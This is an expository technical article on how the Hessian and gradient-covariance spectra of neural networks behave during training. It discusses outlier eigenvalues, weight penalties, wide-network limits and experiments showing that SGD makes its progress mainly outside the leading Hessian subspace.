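$$H_{vv}\approx\frac14\sum_\vartheta \hat y_\vartheta(1-\hat y_\vartheta)\,a_\vartheta a_\vartheta^\top,\qquad G_{vv}\approx\frac14\sum_\vartheta (y_\vartheta-\hat y_\vartheta)^2\,a_\vartheta a_\vartheta^\top,$$

where $y_\vartheta$ and $\hat y_\vartheta$ are the label and the prediction at centre $\vartheta$. The blocks for $W_i$ have the same two weightings, but with $v_i^2\,\phi_i(\vartheta)\,\vartheta\vartheta^\top$ in place of $a_\vartheta a_\vartheta^\top$. Here $\phi_i(\vartheta)$ is the share of cluster $\vartheta$'s examples that switch unit $i$ on. Since $\mu$ and $-\mu$ have the same outer product, four clusters give only two directions. The residual-weighted remainder drops out of all these blocks because ReLU is linear on either side of its kink, and no example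 lands exactly on the kink.

The second layer's leading subspace reveals more than the first layer's. One could find the first-layer subspace from the raw inputs alone, as in the single-layer problem. This wouldn't work for the second-layer subspace, because it depends on the random starting weights and the path of training.

The formulas also show that the first-layer blocks reveal little about an individual unit. If unit $i$ has learned to detect $\mu$, it is on for every example near $\mu$, for none near $-\mu$, and for about half of the examples near each of $\nu$ and $-\nu$. If the network also classifies all four clusters equally well, the coefficient of $\mu\mu^\top$ equals that of $\nu\nu^\top$ in both matrices. The two leading eigenvalues are then equal, so neither block distinguishes the direction the unit has learned, $\mu$, from the one it ignores, $\nu$. In the single-layer problem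 with orthonormal means, by contrast, the top eigenvector pointed at the right class mean.

### Outliers that appear during training

The Hessian has outliers from the start in the single-layer problem. The second-layer block in the XOR network begins with a single outlier, which Ben Arous and colleagues attribute to ReLU outputs never being negative.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. With $\lambda=10$ and random first-layer weights of length 1, each hidden unit's output has a mean of about 0.13 and a variance of about 0.034. The second-moment matrix of twenty such outputs has one eigenvalue near 0.35, along the direction in which all the outputs increase together, and nineteen near 0.034. These eigenvalues don't reflect the clusters, because a random weight vector in a thousand dimensions is almost perpendicular to $\mu$ and $\nu$. Each $a_\vartheta$ therefore starts with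 a squared length of only about 0.01, which is too small to stand out from the noise.

As the first layer turns towards $\mu$ and $\nu$, the responses $a_\vartheta$ grow. In the noise-free equations with $\beta=0.01$, each response that survives ends with a squared length of about 3.2, and four eigenvalues are then separate from the bulk. Ben Arous and colleagues describe this as a version of the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in which the signal grows during training. Adding a weak signal in one direction to a large random matrix leaves the top eigenvalue at the edge of the bulk, with an eigenvector that is mostly noise. An eigenvalue separates from the bulk only when the signal passes a threshold, and its eigenvector then points partly along the signal.

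SGD doesn't always find a good classifier. Ben Arous and colleagues ran it from starting points that led to networks able to detect one, two, three or all four clusters, and the second-layer block of G developed the same number of outliers. This follows from the formula for $G_{vv}$. If no hidden unit responds to $-\nu$, then $a_{-\nu}$ is zero and its term vanishes. The network's prediction on that cluster stays at one half, so these examples have the largest errors in the data set, but they contribute nothing to the second-layer block of either matrix.

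How often this happens follows from the noise-free equations, though the published work doesn't include the calculation. In those equations $v_i$ never changes sign. If it starts positive, unit $i$ ends up detecting $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and if it starts negative, $\nu$ or $-\nu$. The tiny initial overlap between $W_i$ and the centre decides which of the pair. Each unit therefore ends up with one of the four clusters at random, and the chance that every cluster gets at least one unit is

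$$1-4\left(\tfrac34\right)^K+6\left(\tfrac12\right)^K-4\left(\tfrac14\right)^K.$$

This is 9% for four units, 78% for ten and 99% for twenty. The increase with width is consistent with the finding of Ben Arous and colleagues that the probability of a poor classifier shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider.

This is the best evidence so far that outliers can reflect what a network has learned, since their number tracks the number of clusters the hidden layer detects. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using the number of outliers to decide when to stop training. That would work only if one knew how many clusters to expect, which is four here although there are only two labels. High alignment does not indicate success, because the weights align with the leading subspace just as well when the network has missed a cluster as when it has found them all.

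### What a strong penalty leaves

So far, the weight penalty has mainly kept the weights finite. A strong penalty also changes which directions the network learns. The calculation below is a simple Taylor expansion, not a published theorem.

Training with a penalty minimises $L(\theta)+\frac\beta2\|\theta\|^2$. At a stationary point the derivative is zero, so

$$\theta=-\frac1\beta\nabla L(\theta).$$

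If $\beta$ is large, $\theta$ must be small, and one can expand the gradient around zero. Let $g$ and $H$ be the mean gradient and the Hessian of $L$ at $\theta=0$. Then $\nabla L(\theta)=g+H\theta+O(\|\theta\|^2)$, and substituting this into the right-hand side repeatedly gives

$$\theta=-\frac g\beta+\frac{Hg}{\beta^2}+O\!\left(\frac1{\beta^3}\right).$$

The mean gradient gives the leading term of the solution, and curvature only adds a correction. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $h$, the correction multiplies the weight by $1-h/\beta$, so it shrinks the weights most where the loss curves upwards most sharply. A leading Hessian direction becomes a large part of the solution only if the mean gradient already points in that direction.

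We can check this expansion on the linear model from the start. With both weights at zero, its two examples give $g=(-2,1)$ and $H=\mathrm{diag}(2,0.5)$. For $\beta=10$ the first term is $(0.2,-0.1)$, and adding the second gives $(0.16,-0.095)$. The exact solution is $(0.167,-0.095)$. Without any penalty, the solution is $(1,-2)$. A strong penalty therefore keeps the weight vector mostly along the first axis, where the gradient at zero is larger in magnitude, but with a weak penalty training continues until the second weight is larger in magnitude.

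G can help to find $g$ because $G=\Sigma+gg^\top$, but $g$ is the top eigenvector of G only if $\Sigma$, the variation between examples, doesn't outweigh $gg^\top$. The $gg^\top$ term gave G an advantage over the Hessian in the ten-class example with zero weights, and the expansion explains why this advantage matters most when the penalty is strong.

### Why the XOR theorems need a penalty below 1/8

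In the XOR network at zero weights, the gradient with respect to each $W_i$ contains the factor $v_i$, and the gradient with respect to $v_i$ contains the hidden unit's output. Both factors are zero, so $g=0$ and the first-order term of the expansion vanishes. Whether the network learns anything under a strong penalty therefore depends on the second derivatives.

Ben Arous and colleagues take the threshold $\beta=1/8$ from their earlier analysis of how this network trains. The following derivation is a shorter one, and it isn't theirs. Near zero, the predictions are close to one half, and the loss is approximately $\log2-(y-\frac12)f$, where $f$ is the input to $\sigma$. Averaging over the four noise-free clusters, where $y-\frac12$ is $\frac12$ at $\pm\mu$ and $-\frac12$ at $\pm\nu$, gives

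$$L\approx\log 2-\frac18\sum_i v_i\big(|W_i\cdot\mu|-|W_i\cdot\nu|\big).$$

The factor $1/8$ is the probability of each cluster, $1/4$, times the size of the residual, $1/2$. Take a single unit with $v_i=v>0$ and $W_i=a\mu$, where $a>0$. Together with its penalty, it contributes

$$-\frac18va+\frac\beta2(v^2+a^2).$$

For weights of a given total size, this is lowest at $v=a$, where it equals $(\beta-\frac18)a^2$. If $\beta$ is below $1/8$, the unit lowers the objective by growing. If $\beta$ is above $1/8$, any growth adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, and all the weights shrink to zero. While $v$ is positive, a component of $W_i$ along $\nu$ raises the loss whatever its sign.

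The fixed points of the noise-free equations confirm the threshold. For every cluster that the network detects, the penalty balances the gradient when the probability of the wrong label is exactly $4\beta$. The network therefore assigns the correct label a probability of 96% at $\beta=0.01$ and 60% at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1/8$ the required error probability reaches one half, the value for a network with zero weights, so no non-zero solution exists above that $\beta$. The alignment theorems fail trivially there because the weight vectors shrink to zero and have no direction.

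In the plane of $v$ and $a$, the second derivatives of the loss near zero form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-\frac18\\-\frac18&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-\frac18$ and $\frac18$. Both diagonal entries are zero. The curvature that starts the learning lies entirely between the two layers, in a block that comparisons of one layer at a time leave out. This is a real limitation of the theorems, since someone who inspected only the first-layer and second-layer blocks near zero would see nothing happening in either.

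When the XOR network starts to form features, every per-example gradient is zero, so G doesn't show the coupling in any block. The Gauss-Newton part of H doesn't show it either. The coupling is in the residual-weighted remainder of H, and the direction along which the network begins to learn has a negative eigenvalue. The full Hessian therefore contains this direction and G does not, which reverses their order of importance in the single-layer expansion.

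In deeper networks, even the Hessian is uninformative at zero. If the output is a product of three or more layers of weights, such as $abc$, all its first and second derivatives vanish when every weight is zero. Any positive penalty then makes zero a local minimum, so a network that starts close enough to zero learns nothing, even if there is a much better solution further away.

### Deep linear models at their best solution

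*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) studies that better solution. Its model treats the inputs to the last $L$ layers as free trainable variables, which stand in for a very flexible network below. The layers are linear, the loss is squared error, and a penalty applies to both the weights and the free variables. If the penalty is below a threshold, every global optimum shows *deep neural collapse*, meaning that in each layer all examples of a class have the same features, and the feature vectors of different classes are perpendicular and equally long.

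With $k$ classes, the Hessian block of an intermediate layer then has exactly $k^2$ non-zero eigenvalues, all equal. Its eigenvectors are the products

$$\hat m_c^{(l+1)}\otimes\hat m_{c'}^{(l)},$$

where $\hat m_c^{(l)}$ is the normalised feature vector of class $c$ in layer $l$. Moving the weights along one of these takes the features of class $c'$ and adds some of the next layer's features for class $c$. The gradient of the loss, leaving out the penalty, uses only the $k$ eigenvectors with $c=c'$. For ten classes, that is 10 directions out of 100.

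At the optimum, the gradients of the penalty and the loss cancel, so each layer's weights satisfy $\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)/\beta$. The weights therefore lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace as the loss gradient. The Hessian block can't identify this subspace, because its non-zero eigenvalues are all equal.

G picks out the $k$ directions that the weights use, which follows from the formulas of Garrod and Keating with one more step. All the examples of class $c$ have the same gradient, a multiple of $\hat m_c^{(l+1)}\otimes\hat m_c^{(l)}$, so the G block has exactly $k$ non-zero eigenvalues, one for each of these directions. If the network's output for each class is $s$ times the target, with $s$ slightly below 1 because of the penalty, these eigenvalues are $(1-s)^2$ times the corresponding eigenvalues of H. At $s=0.9$ they are a hundred times smaller. As in the ten-class mixture, G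 is more selective than H but has much smaller eigenvalues.

In a simulation with four classes and four layers, Garrod and Keating saw 16 eigenvalues leave the bulk and converge to a common value. The predicted eigenvectors became eigenvectors early in training, though they weren't at the start. They extend the results to ReLU layers, where collapse often occurs although it isn't always the best solution. They also prove that under mild assumptions the full Hessian has the same pattern as its layer blocks. With squared loss, Papyan's group of about $k^2$ smaller eigenvalues doesn't separate from the $k$ largest, but it does in Garrod and Keating's version with cross-entropy.

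The model has no inputs, which limits what it can show about learning. Since training can place the features anywhere, shuffling the labels would change only which class each example belongs to. This fits the ten large eigenvalues that Gur-Ari and colleagues found after shuffling the MNIST labels. The model therefore accounts for the directions a network uses once it has fitted its training labels, whether or not the network has found a pattern in the data.

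### Very wide networks with fixed features

The width of a layer is its number of units. As the hidden layers of a network become very wide, under the usual scaling of the weights, each weight needs to move less and less for the outputs to change by a given amount. In the limit, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters stay as they were at the start. Training then depends only on the *neural tangent kernel*, which for a network with one output is

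$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

With squared loss, G differs from the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian H only in weighting each example by its squared residual, and both use the same output derivatives, which stay fixed during training. The Gauss-Newton part therefore doesn't change, and its leading directions depend on the inputs and the random starting weights but not on the labels. Hidden units keep computing practically the same functions as before training, so in that sense the network learns no features, and G and H agree here because the features stay fixed.

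Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) proved in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* that the residual-weighted remainder of the Hessian becomes orthogonal to the Gauss-Newton part as the width grows, meaning that the product of the two matrices tends to zero. The remainder's largest eigenvalue also tends to zero, but the sum of its squared eigenvalues doesn't until the network fits the data, because the number of eigenvalues contributing to the sum grows as each one shrinks. The outliers of H in this limit therefore come only from the kernel.

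In tests on 256 shrunken MNIST digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, the theory's predicted averages for the first four moments of the spectrum closely matched the averages measured over 250 trials. The proof keeps the number of examples fixed while the width goes to infinity and requires a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover ReLU itself.

*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion less formally. It argues that the top Hessian eigenvalues follow those of the kernel, while the others shrink as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ with one hidden layer and as $1/\text{width}$ with more. The second rate looks too fast, because Jacot and colleagues bound the rank of the remainder by a multiple of the width, and a matrix of that rank whose squared eigenvalues have a fixed positive sum must have at least one eigenvalue of order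 $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ or larger. In both arguments, the remainder's eigenvalues still vanish in the infinite-width limit.

Jacot and colleagues also give a reason why a network may have about as many outliers as classes before it has learned anything. In some deep networks, depending on the activation function, the kernel becomes nearly the same for every pair of inputs. Each output then has one dominant eigenvalue, and moving along its eigenvector raises or lowers that output for every input. A ten-class network would have ten such eigenvalues even if its inputs did not fall into classes. Normalising the activations can remove this effect, which may partly explain why batch normalisation so often blurs the gap between outliers and bulk.

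The Fisher information has a similar spectrum in wide networks with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, found that most of its eigenvalues are close to zero while the largest is huge, across a wide class of architectures. They use the largest eigenvalue to estimate how big a learning rate gradient descent can use, which doesn't require the corresponding eigenvector to be meaningful. A follow-up, *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), extends the calculation to related matrices but doesn't derive the full spectrum. Ben Arous and colleagues credit Fan and Wang with deriving the overall distribution of eigenvalues at initialisation in the tangent-kernel limit. That distribution describes the bulk well but may not show a handful of outliers.

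In the tangent-kernel limit, the gradient can be calculated exactly throughout training, and the result counts against the view that training stays in the leading subspace. Along an eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton part with eigenvalue $h$, the error decays as $e^{-ht}$ under continuous gradient descent, and the gradient is proportional to $\sqrt h$ times the remaining error. The total movement along that eigenvector over the whole of training is therefore proportional to the initial error divided by $\sqrt h$.

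Suppose two such directions have $h=100$ and $h=1$, with equal initial errors. The gradient starts with an alignment of 0.995 with the leading direction. By $t=0.05$, the error along that direction has almost gone, and the gradient's alignment with it has fallen to 0.07. By the end, the weights have moved ten times as far along the flatter direction, so their total displacement has an alignment of 0.10 with the leading direction.

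The outcome would be different if most of the initial error lay along the leading direction, as it may when the labels follow the main groupings in the data. Even then, the gradient would leave that direction once the network had fitted that part of the error. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw the gradient stay in the leading subspace for long stretches of training, which smooth descent with a fixed kernel would not produce.

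### Very wide networks that learn features

Whether a wide network learns features depends on how one scales its output. *Mean-field* scaling divides the output by an extra factor of $\sqrt{\text{width}}$ and raises the learning rate to compensate. The weights then have to move further to produce the same output, so the kernel changes during training.

Jacot and colleagues calculated the effect on the Hessian at initialisation. The remainder becomes larger relative to the Gauss-Newton part by a factor of $\sqrt{\text{width}}$, enough to dominate the sum of the squared eigenvalues. They suggest that a dominant remainder may characterise networks that learn features. They have no corresponding result for later in training, and a large sum of squares needn't mean a large top eigenvalue. Still, their suggestion is consistent with the XOR network near zero, where the term that started the learning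 was also part of the remainder. In the tangent-kernel case, where H and its Gauss-Newton part share all their outliers, the network learns no features.

For the very first step, there is now an exact account of what mean-field networks learn. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, take one step of gradient descent in an infinitely wide linear network. They compare the examples' features through a kernel matrix, which holds the inner products between the features of every pair of examples. It starts out equal to the kernel matrix of the raw inputs, $K_x$, and after the step the one for layer $\ell$ is

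$$K_x+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,(1^2+2^2+\dots+\ell^2)\;K_xy\,y^\top K_x,$$

where $y$ is the vector of all targets. The new term has rank one. The vector $K_xy$ measures how strongly each example overlaps with the target-weighted sum of the inputs, which is the input direction of the mean gradient at the start. The term is thirty times stronger in the fourth layer than in the first. What the network learns first is therefore the mean gradient's direction, as in the expansion for strong penalties, though here it's the small initial output and not a penalty that removes the effect of curvature.

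This learning is modest, however. Bhandarkar and Hanin fit a penalized regression on the new features and find that its predictions are those of the original features multiplied by a constant. The constant improves accuracy only if the inputs have one direction of unusually high variance that is also related to the target. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, a well-tuned regression on the original features does at least as well.

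Large width can also reduce the target's influence on the gradient. *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (Deng, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gradient of a single weight matrix by its own transpose and averages over random starting weights. The result is a second moment of gradients, like the G-matrix, but the G-matrix averages over examples. For the second layer of a ReLU network, the paper finds that this matrix is the sum of a part that depends on the target, which grows in proportion to the width, and a multiple of the identity, which grows as the width squared. Because the random weights are unscaled, a wide network's initial outputs are so large that most of the gradient goes toward correcting them. The target's share of the matrix falls roughly as one over the width, and the rest of the matrix is the same in every direction.

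Real inputs have directions of high variance, and two-layer networks respond to them whether or not they are useful. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, gave the inputs one such direction, $q$, and studied the gradient of the first layer under both tangent-kernel and mean-field scaling. Nearly all of this gradient can be accounted for by two input directions, $q$ and a residual-weighted average of the inputs with their $q$ component removed.

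The balance between the two directions depends on the variance along $q$. In the theory, the residual-weighted direction can explain the gradient alone as long as this variance grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Between $\sqrt n$ and $n$, explaining the gradient can require both directions, and beyond $n$, $q$ can dominate. With the 750 examples used in the simulations, and other inputs of variance 1, these limits would be about 27 and 750. ReLU weakens the residual-weighted part compared with smooth activation functions. Weight penalties also shift the balance. Among other common regularisers, adding noise to the inputs favours the residual-weighted direction, and penalising the network's sensitivity to its inputs favours $q$.

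In the single-layer mixture, a noisy direction $q$ unrelated to the labels could dominate both G and H, but the classifier never learned it because the mean gradient had no component along it. Sonthalia and colleagues show that with a hidden layer, the first-layer weights can move along $q$. Each unit's slope depends on where an input lies along $q$, so the errors needn't cancel within a unit even if they are uncorrelated with $q$ overall.

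## The view that the leading directions carry oscillation, not progress

Because the gradient lies in the Hessian's leading subspace, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may happen there. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by keeping only the part of each update that lies in that subspace, and training stopped. A valley with two parameters shows how a gradient can point almost entirely along directions in which training makes no progress.

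### A steep valley with two parameters

Song and colleagues use the loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2).$$

The floor of this valley runs along the $y$ axis and slopes gently down to the minimum at the origin. The Hessian has eigenvalue 1000 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, so the leading direction is the $x$ axis, which runs across the valley.

A step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-1000\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. The steep coordinate, $x$, shrinks only if $\eta$ is below 0.002. In general, this stability limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Exactly at the limit, each step multiplies $x$ by $-1$, so the weights jump back and forth between the two walls.

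Suppose training starts at $(0.01,1)$ with $\eta=0.002$.

| | Start | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $y$ | 1 | 0.135 |
| Part of the loss due to $x$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Part of the loss due to $y$ | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Alignment of the gradient with the $x$ axis | 0.995 | 0.9999 |

The weights travel 20 units back and forth across the valley and return to their starting $x$. They move only 0.865 units along the valley, and that movement accounts for the whole fall in the loss. The loss would fall exactly as before if we kept only the $y$ part of each update, but would stay at 0.55 if we kept only the $x$ part.

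Gur-Ari and colleagues' argument relied on a first-order approximation, which here predicts that the first step lowers the loss by $\eta\|g\|^2=0.202$. The loss actually falls by 0.002, because the second-order term, $\frac12\eta^2g^\top Hg=0.200$, cancels nearly all the predicted decrease. This term is largest where curvature is strongest, so the approximation is least accurate in the leading subspace.

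With half the step size, $x$ reaches zero in one step and the gradient then points along the valley floor, so the alignment goes from nearly 1 to 0 even though the valley is the same.

### Noise can do the same at small steps

To imitate SGD, Song and colleagues split this loss into two examples, $L+100xy$ and $L-100xy$, whose average is $L$. They set $\eta=0.0001$, far below the stability limit. Full-batch gradient descent then settles on the valley floor, and its alignment with the steep axis drops to nearly 0.

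SGD picks one of the two examples at random, so each step also pushes $x$ by $0.01y$ to one side or the other. These pushes keep $x$ at a typical size of about $0.023y$. The curvature across the valley is 1,000 times the curvature along it, so even this close to the floor, the gradient across the valley is typically about 23 times the gradient along it.

We can also compute G for this example. On the valley floor, the two gradients are $(100y,y)$ and $(-100y,y)$, so

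$$G=y^2\begin{pmatrix}10{,}000&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

G and H have the same eigenvectors in the same order. The mean gradient, $(0,y)$, lies along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue. The only useful direction can therefore rank last in both matrices even when they agree perfectly.

### Training with part of each update removed

Song and colleagues trained three small networks with squared error, batches of 50 and a constant learning rate. SST2 is a collection of sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

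| Network | Training data | Leading directions | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers, width 200, tanh | First 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers, width 32, ReLU | First 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, hidden dimension 64 | First 1,000 SST2 sentences | 2 | 0.001 |

They ran ordinary SGD until a moving average of the gradient's alignment with the leading subspace exceeded 0.95. Then they either continued with SGD, kept only the part of each update inside the subspace (Dom-SGD), or removed that part (Bulk-SGD). Dom-SGD recomputed the subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain its failure.

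Under Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling at the switch and slowly rose in the long run. Under Bulk-SGD, it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though Bulk-SGD discards most of every update. Both networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8. In a preliminary run on the full MNIST dataset, Bulk-SGD matched SGD's test accuracy, but Dom-SGD did not.

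The distances fit the valley picture. After the switch, the weights stayed close to their starting point under Dom-SGD, while under SGD and Bulk-SGD they moved away steadily and at similar rates.

Song and colleagues then removed the noise by switching the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000. The alignment dropped to nearly 0 almost at once. When they switched from gradient descent to SGD instead, it jumped to nearly 1. Using smaller batches also raised the alignment, as did adding Gaussian noise to full-batch steps. Yet at this learning rate, SGD and gradient descent followed almost the same path through parameter space. I think this is stronger evidence against the idea that alignment is a sign of learning than the failure of Dom-SGD is, because the alignment changed drastically while the network learned much the same thing.

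Large learning rates produce the alignment even without noise. In full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, or *sharpness*, tends to rise during training until it reaches the stability limit $2/\eta$. It then stays near that limit while the loss falls unevenly, a regime called the *edge of stability*. In the valley example, the step size had to be chosen carefully to keep the iterates bouncing without settling or diverging, but a network's sharpness moves to the limit by itself. With $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 20, and when the MNIST network's sharpness reached it, the gradient's alignment rose sharply to nearly 1. From step 2,500, updates confined to the leading subspace again failed to lower the loss, while updates confined to the bulk lowered it as well as full updates did.

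Momentum, which averages recent gradients, cancels some of the oscillation. In the MNIST network, the updates' alignment with the leading subspace was 0.5 to 0.8 when training with momentum and 0.05 to 0.5 with Adam. Keeping only the leading part of the updates still stopped training in both cases. Song and colleagues also measured an effective learning rate within each subspace, which is the size of the step against the gradient there divided by the size of the gradient there. For the transformer, this rate was 0.01 in both subspaces with full-batch gradient descent, while Adam with momentum averaged 2.66 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the leading subspace. Across their experiments, training tended to be faster when the effective learning rate in the bulk was higher.

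Two papers extend the result to other training methods. In Local SGD, several workers train separate copies of a network for a few steps and then average their weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, projected the averaged update and again found that training stalled in the leading subspace and progressed in the bulk. *AMUSE* (2026) reports that Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the update of each weight matrix, moves more in the bulk than SGD or AdamW does. But orthogonalising can enlarge small components in the leading subspace, which brings back oscillation between the valley walls.

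### Why alignment can fall first and then rise

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory for a quadratic loss with many steep and many flat directions and Gaussian gradient noise. It reports the squared alignment.

Far from the minimum, the noise hardly matters. The steep components shrink fastest, so the gradient's alignment with the leading subspace falls. Eventually the steep components become so small that noise adds as much to them as descent removes. The flat components keep shrinking, so the alignment rises again.

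Deng and colleagues describe this using a critical step size that depends on the current weights. The alignment is expected to fall when the step size is below the critical value and rise when it is above. The critical value drops as the weights approach the minimum, so a constant step size that starts below it can end up above it. Once the alignment is extremely close to 1, it is expected to fall whatever the step size, so it stays just below 1.

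For small steps and noise of equal strength in all directions, the squared alignment settles at the sum of the leading eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. With 50 eigenvalues of 100 and 450 of 1, that is $5000/5450$, or 0.92. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the eigenvalues in both sums are squared and the ratio rises to 0.999. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise variance in real networks grows roughly in proportion to curvature or faster, so the approximate agreement between G and H makes this kind of alignment stronger.

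The theory also explains the projection experiments. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$, where the weight is at distance $c$ from the minimum and the noise has variance $\kappa^2$, one step changes the expected loss by

$$-\eta h^2c^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\big(h^3c^2+h\kappa^2\big).$$

The loss falls only if

$$\eta<\frac{2hc^2}{h^2c^2+\kappa^2}.$$

In the valley, with a noise variance of 100 in both directions and $\eta=0.001$, the steep coordinate settles at a typical size of 0.01. With $c=0.01$ and $h=1000$, the condition gives a step-size limit of exactly 0.001. This equals $\eta$ because the average loss of a settled oscillation is constant. At $y=1$, the limit along the valley floor is about 0.02. A step size between the two limits raises the expected loss across the valley and lowers it along the floor.

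Deng and colleagues prove that such an interval exists whenever the alignment is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap between steep and flat eigenvalues grows. But the flat direction loses its advantage before training ends. In the example, this happens once $y$ falls below about 0.22, where noise outweighs the gradient along the floor too. Deng and colleagues likewise say their explanation applies before the loss has converged.

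In simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 of them steep, the alignment fell and then rose at every eigenvalue ratio tested, from 5 to 500. The initial fall may not occur in neural networks, since Gur-Ari and colleagues saw the alignment rise early in training. A quadratic loss has a fixed Hessian, so it can't describe outlier eigenvalues that grow as the network learns.

### Faster in the bulk, but less stable

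If the steep directions only limit the step size, taking larger steps in the bulk should speed up training. *BSFA* tested this on a small transformer by separately scaling the leading and bulk parts of each SGD update from step 4,000. Scaling the leading part by factors from 0.1 to 3 had little effect on training speed, though larger factors caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training substantially faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge.

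Halving the leading part and multiplying the bulk part by four let ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 match in 50 epochs (passes through the data) the test accuracy that tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. A version of the method that needs less computation let language models with 72 and 134 million parameters match AdamW in roughly half as many steps.

However, removing the leading part of the update can lower accuracy. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, used Bulk-SGD from the first step to train a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the ten leading directions removed from the updates and a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy was 38.6% to 39.0%, against 39.7% for SGD. With twenty directions removed and a learning rate of 0.05, it fell to between 18% and 36%, while SGD stayed at 39.7%.

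Zakarin and Singh trace the instability to sharpness, which kept rising under Bulk-SGD but levelled off under SGD. Song and colleagues had also found that Dom-SGD reduced sharpness and Bulk-SGD increased it. So movement in the leading subspace affects the path of training, even when it doesn't directly lower the loss. When Zakarin and Singh mixed the leading and bulk parts in different proportions, more weight on the bulk gave a lower training loss, but the best test accuracies came from settings that gave the leading part relatively more weight. This complicates the claim that learning happens in the bulk, since learning includes handling new examples.

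They also found a phase in which the leading subspace did carry progress. When they switched the MNIST network to Dom-SGD at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, faster than it did with Bulk-SGD. One would expect this if training descends the valley walls before following the floor. Song and colleagues couldn't have seen this phase, because they switched only after the gradient had aligned.

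### What the steep directions may encode

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for the training examples behind the oscillation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single step. These images fell into pairs of groups that share a conspicuous feature but have different labels. For example, most images with a blue sky show planes, but some show other things, and wheels and headlights appear on both cars and trucks.

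A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" helps one group and hurts the other by a similar amount. Early in training, the network makes real progress by finding a balance between them. Later, as it becomes more sensitive to the feature, its weights swing back and forth across this balance. To check this, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain sky-coloured square. Its predicted class probabilities first settled and then oscillated, mainly along the "plane" axis.

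G can also have a large eigenvalue along a direction where the average gradient is zero, because opposing groups of examples cancel in the average but not in G. Suppose 1% of examples have a gradient of $+10$ along some direction, another 1% have $-10$, and the rest have zero. The mean is zero, but G's value along that direction is $0.02\times100=2$. Along a second direction, every example has a gradient of 0.1. These gradients all have the same sign, yet G's value there is only 0.01, two hundred times smaller.

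In several of these pairs, the examples had much larger individual gradients than random images, and much greater curvature along the top Hessian eigenvector. Rosenfeld and Risteski conclude that the outlier directions are the directions of opposing signals. This conclusion goes further than their measurements, which concern the top eigenvector and groups they sorted by eye. They saw similar patterns in other image classifiers and in text, where a colon may precede either "the" or a new line.

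The oscillation may change which features the network relies on. The network's response to opposing features kept growing with a very small learning rate, but with ordinary gradient descent it slowly declined once the oscillation began. Each swing raises the loss on the group of examples that the feature misleads, which increases that group's gradient and pushes the network to use the feature less.

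### How this fits with the mixture theorems

Song and colleagues say the theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues prove that SGD's updates align with the leading subspace. In the mixture problem, most of each update lies outside that subspace. The theorems are about the weights, so evidence about updates doesn't refute them.

The two kinds of alignment also depend differently on the learning rate. In the networks, the gradient's alignment at small learning rates depended on noise. Ben Arous and colleagues remark that lowering the learning rate below $1/d$ doesn't affect their main alignment results, so bouncing can't be why the weights align in their model.

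But I don't think this settles the disagreement, because the projection test would give opposite results in the two settings. In the noise-free example with ten classes, after the first step separates ten leading Hessian directions from the rest, the full gradient lies in their span. Keeping only those directions would leave training unchanged, and removing them would stop it. Song and colleagues found the reverse in their networks. The theorems are correct about the mixture, where the class means are all there is to learn, but the networks evidently had more to learn.

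Song and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, which doesn't show whether the final weights lie in the final leading subspace. They also mention an earlier experiment in which researchers trained ResNet8 within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. They had found those dimensions from the path the weights took in a previous run. In the valley, this method would pick the $y$ axis, where the lasting movement is. Learning can therefore be low-dimensional even if it happens outside the Hessian's leading subspace.

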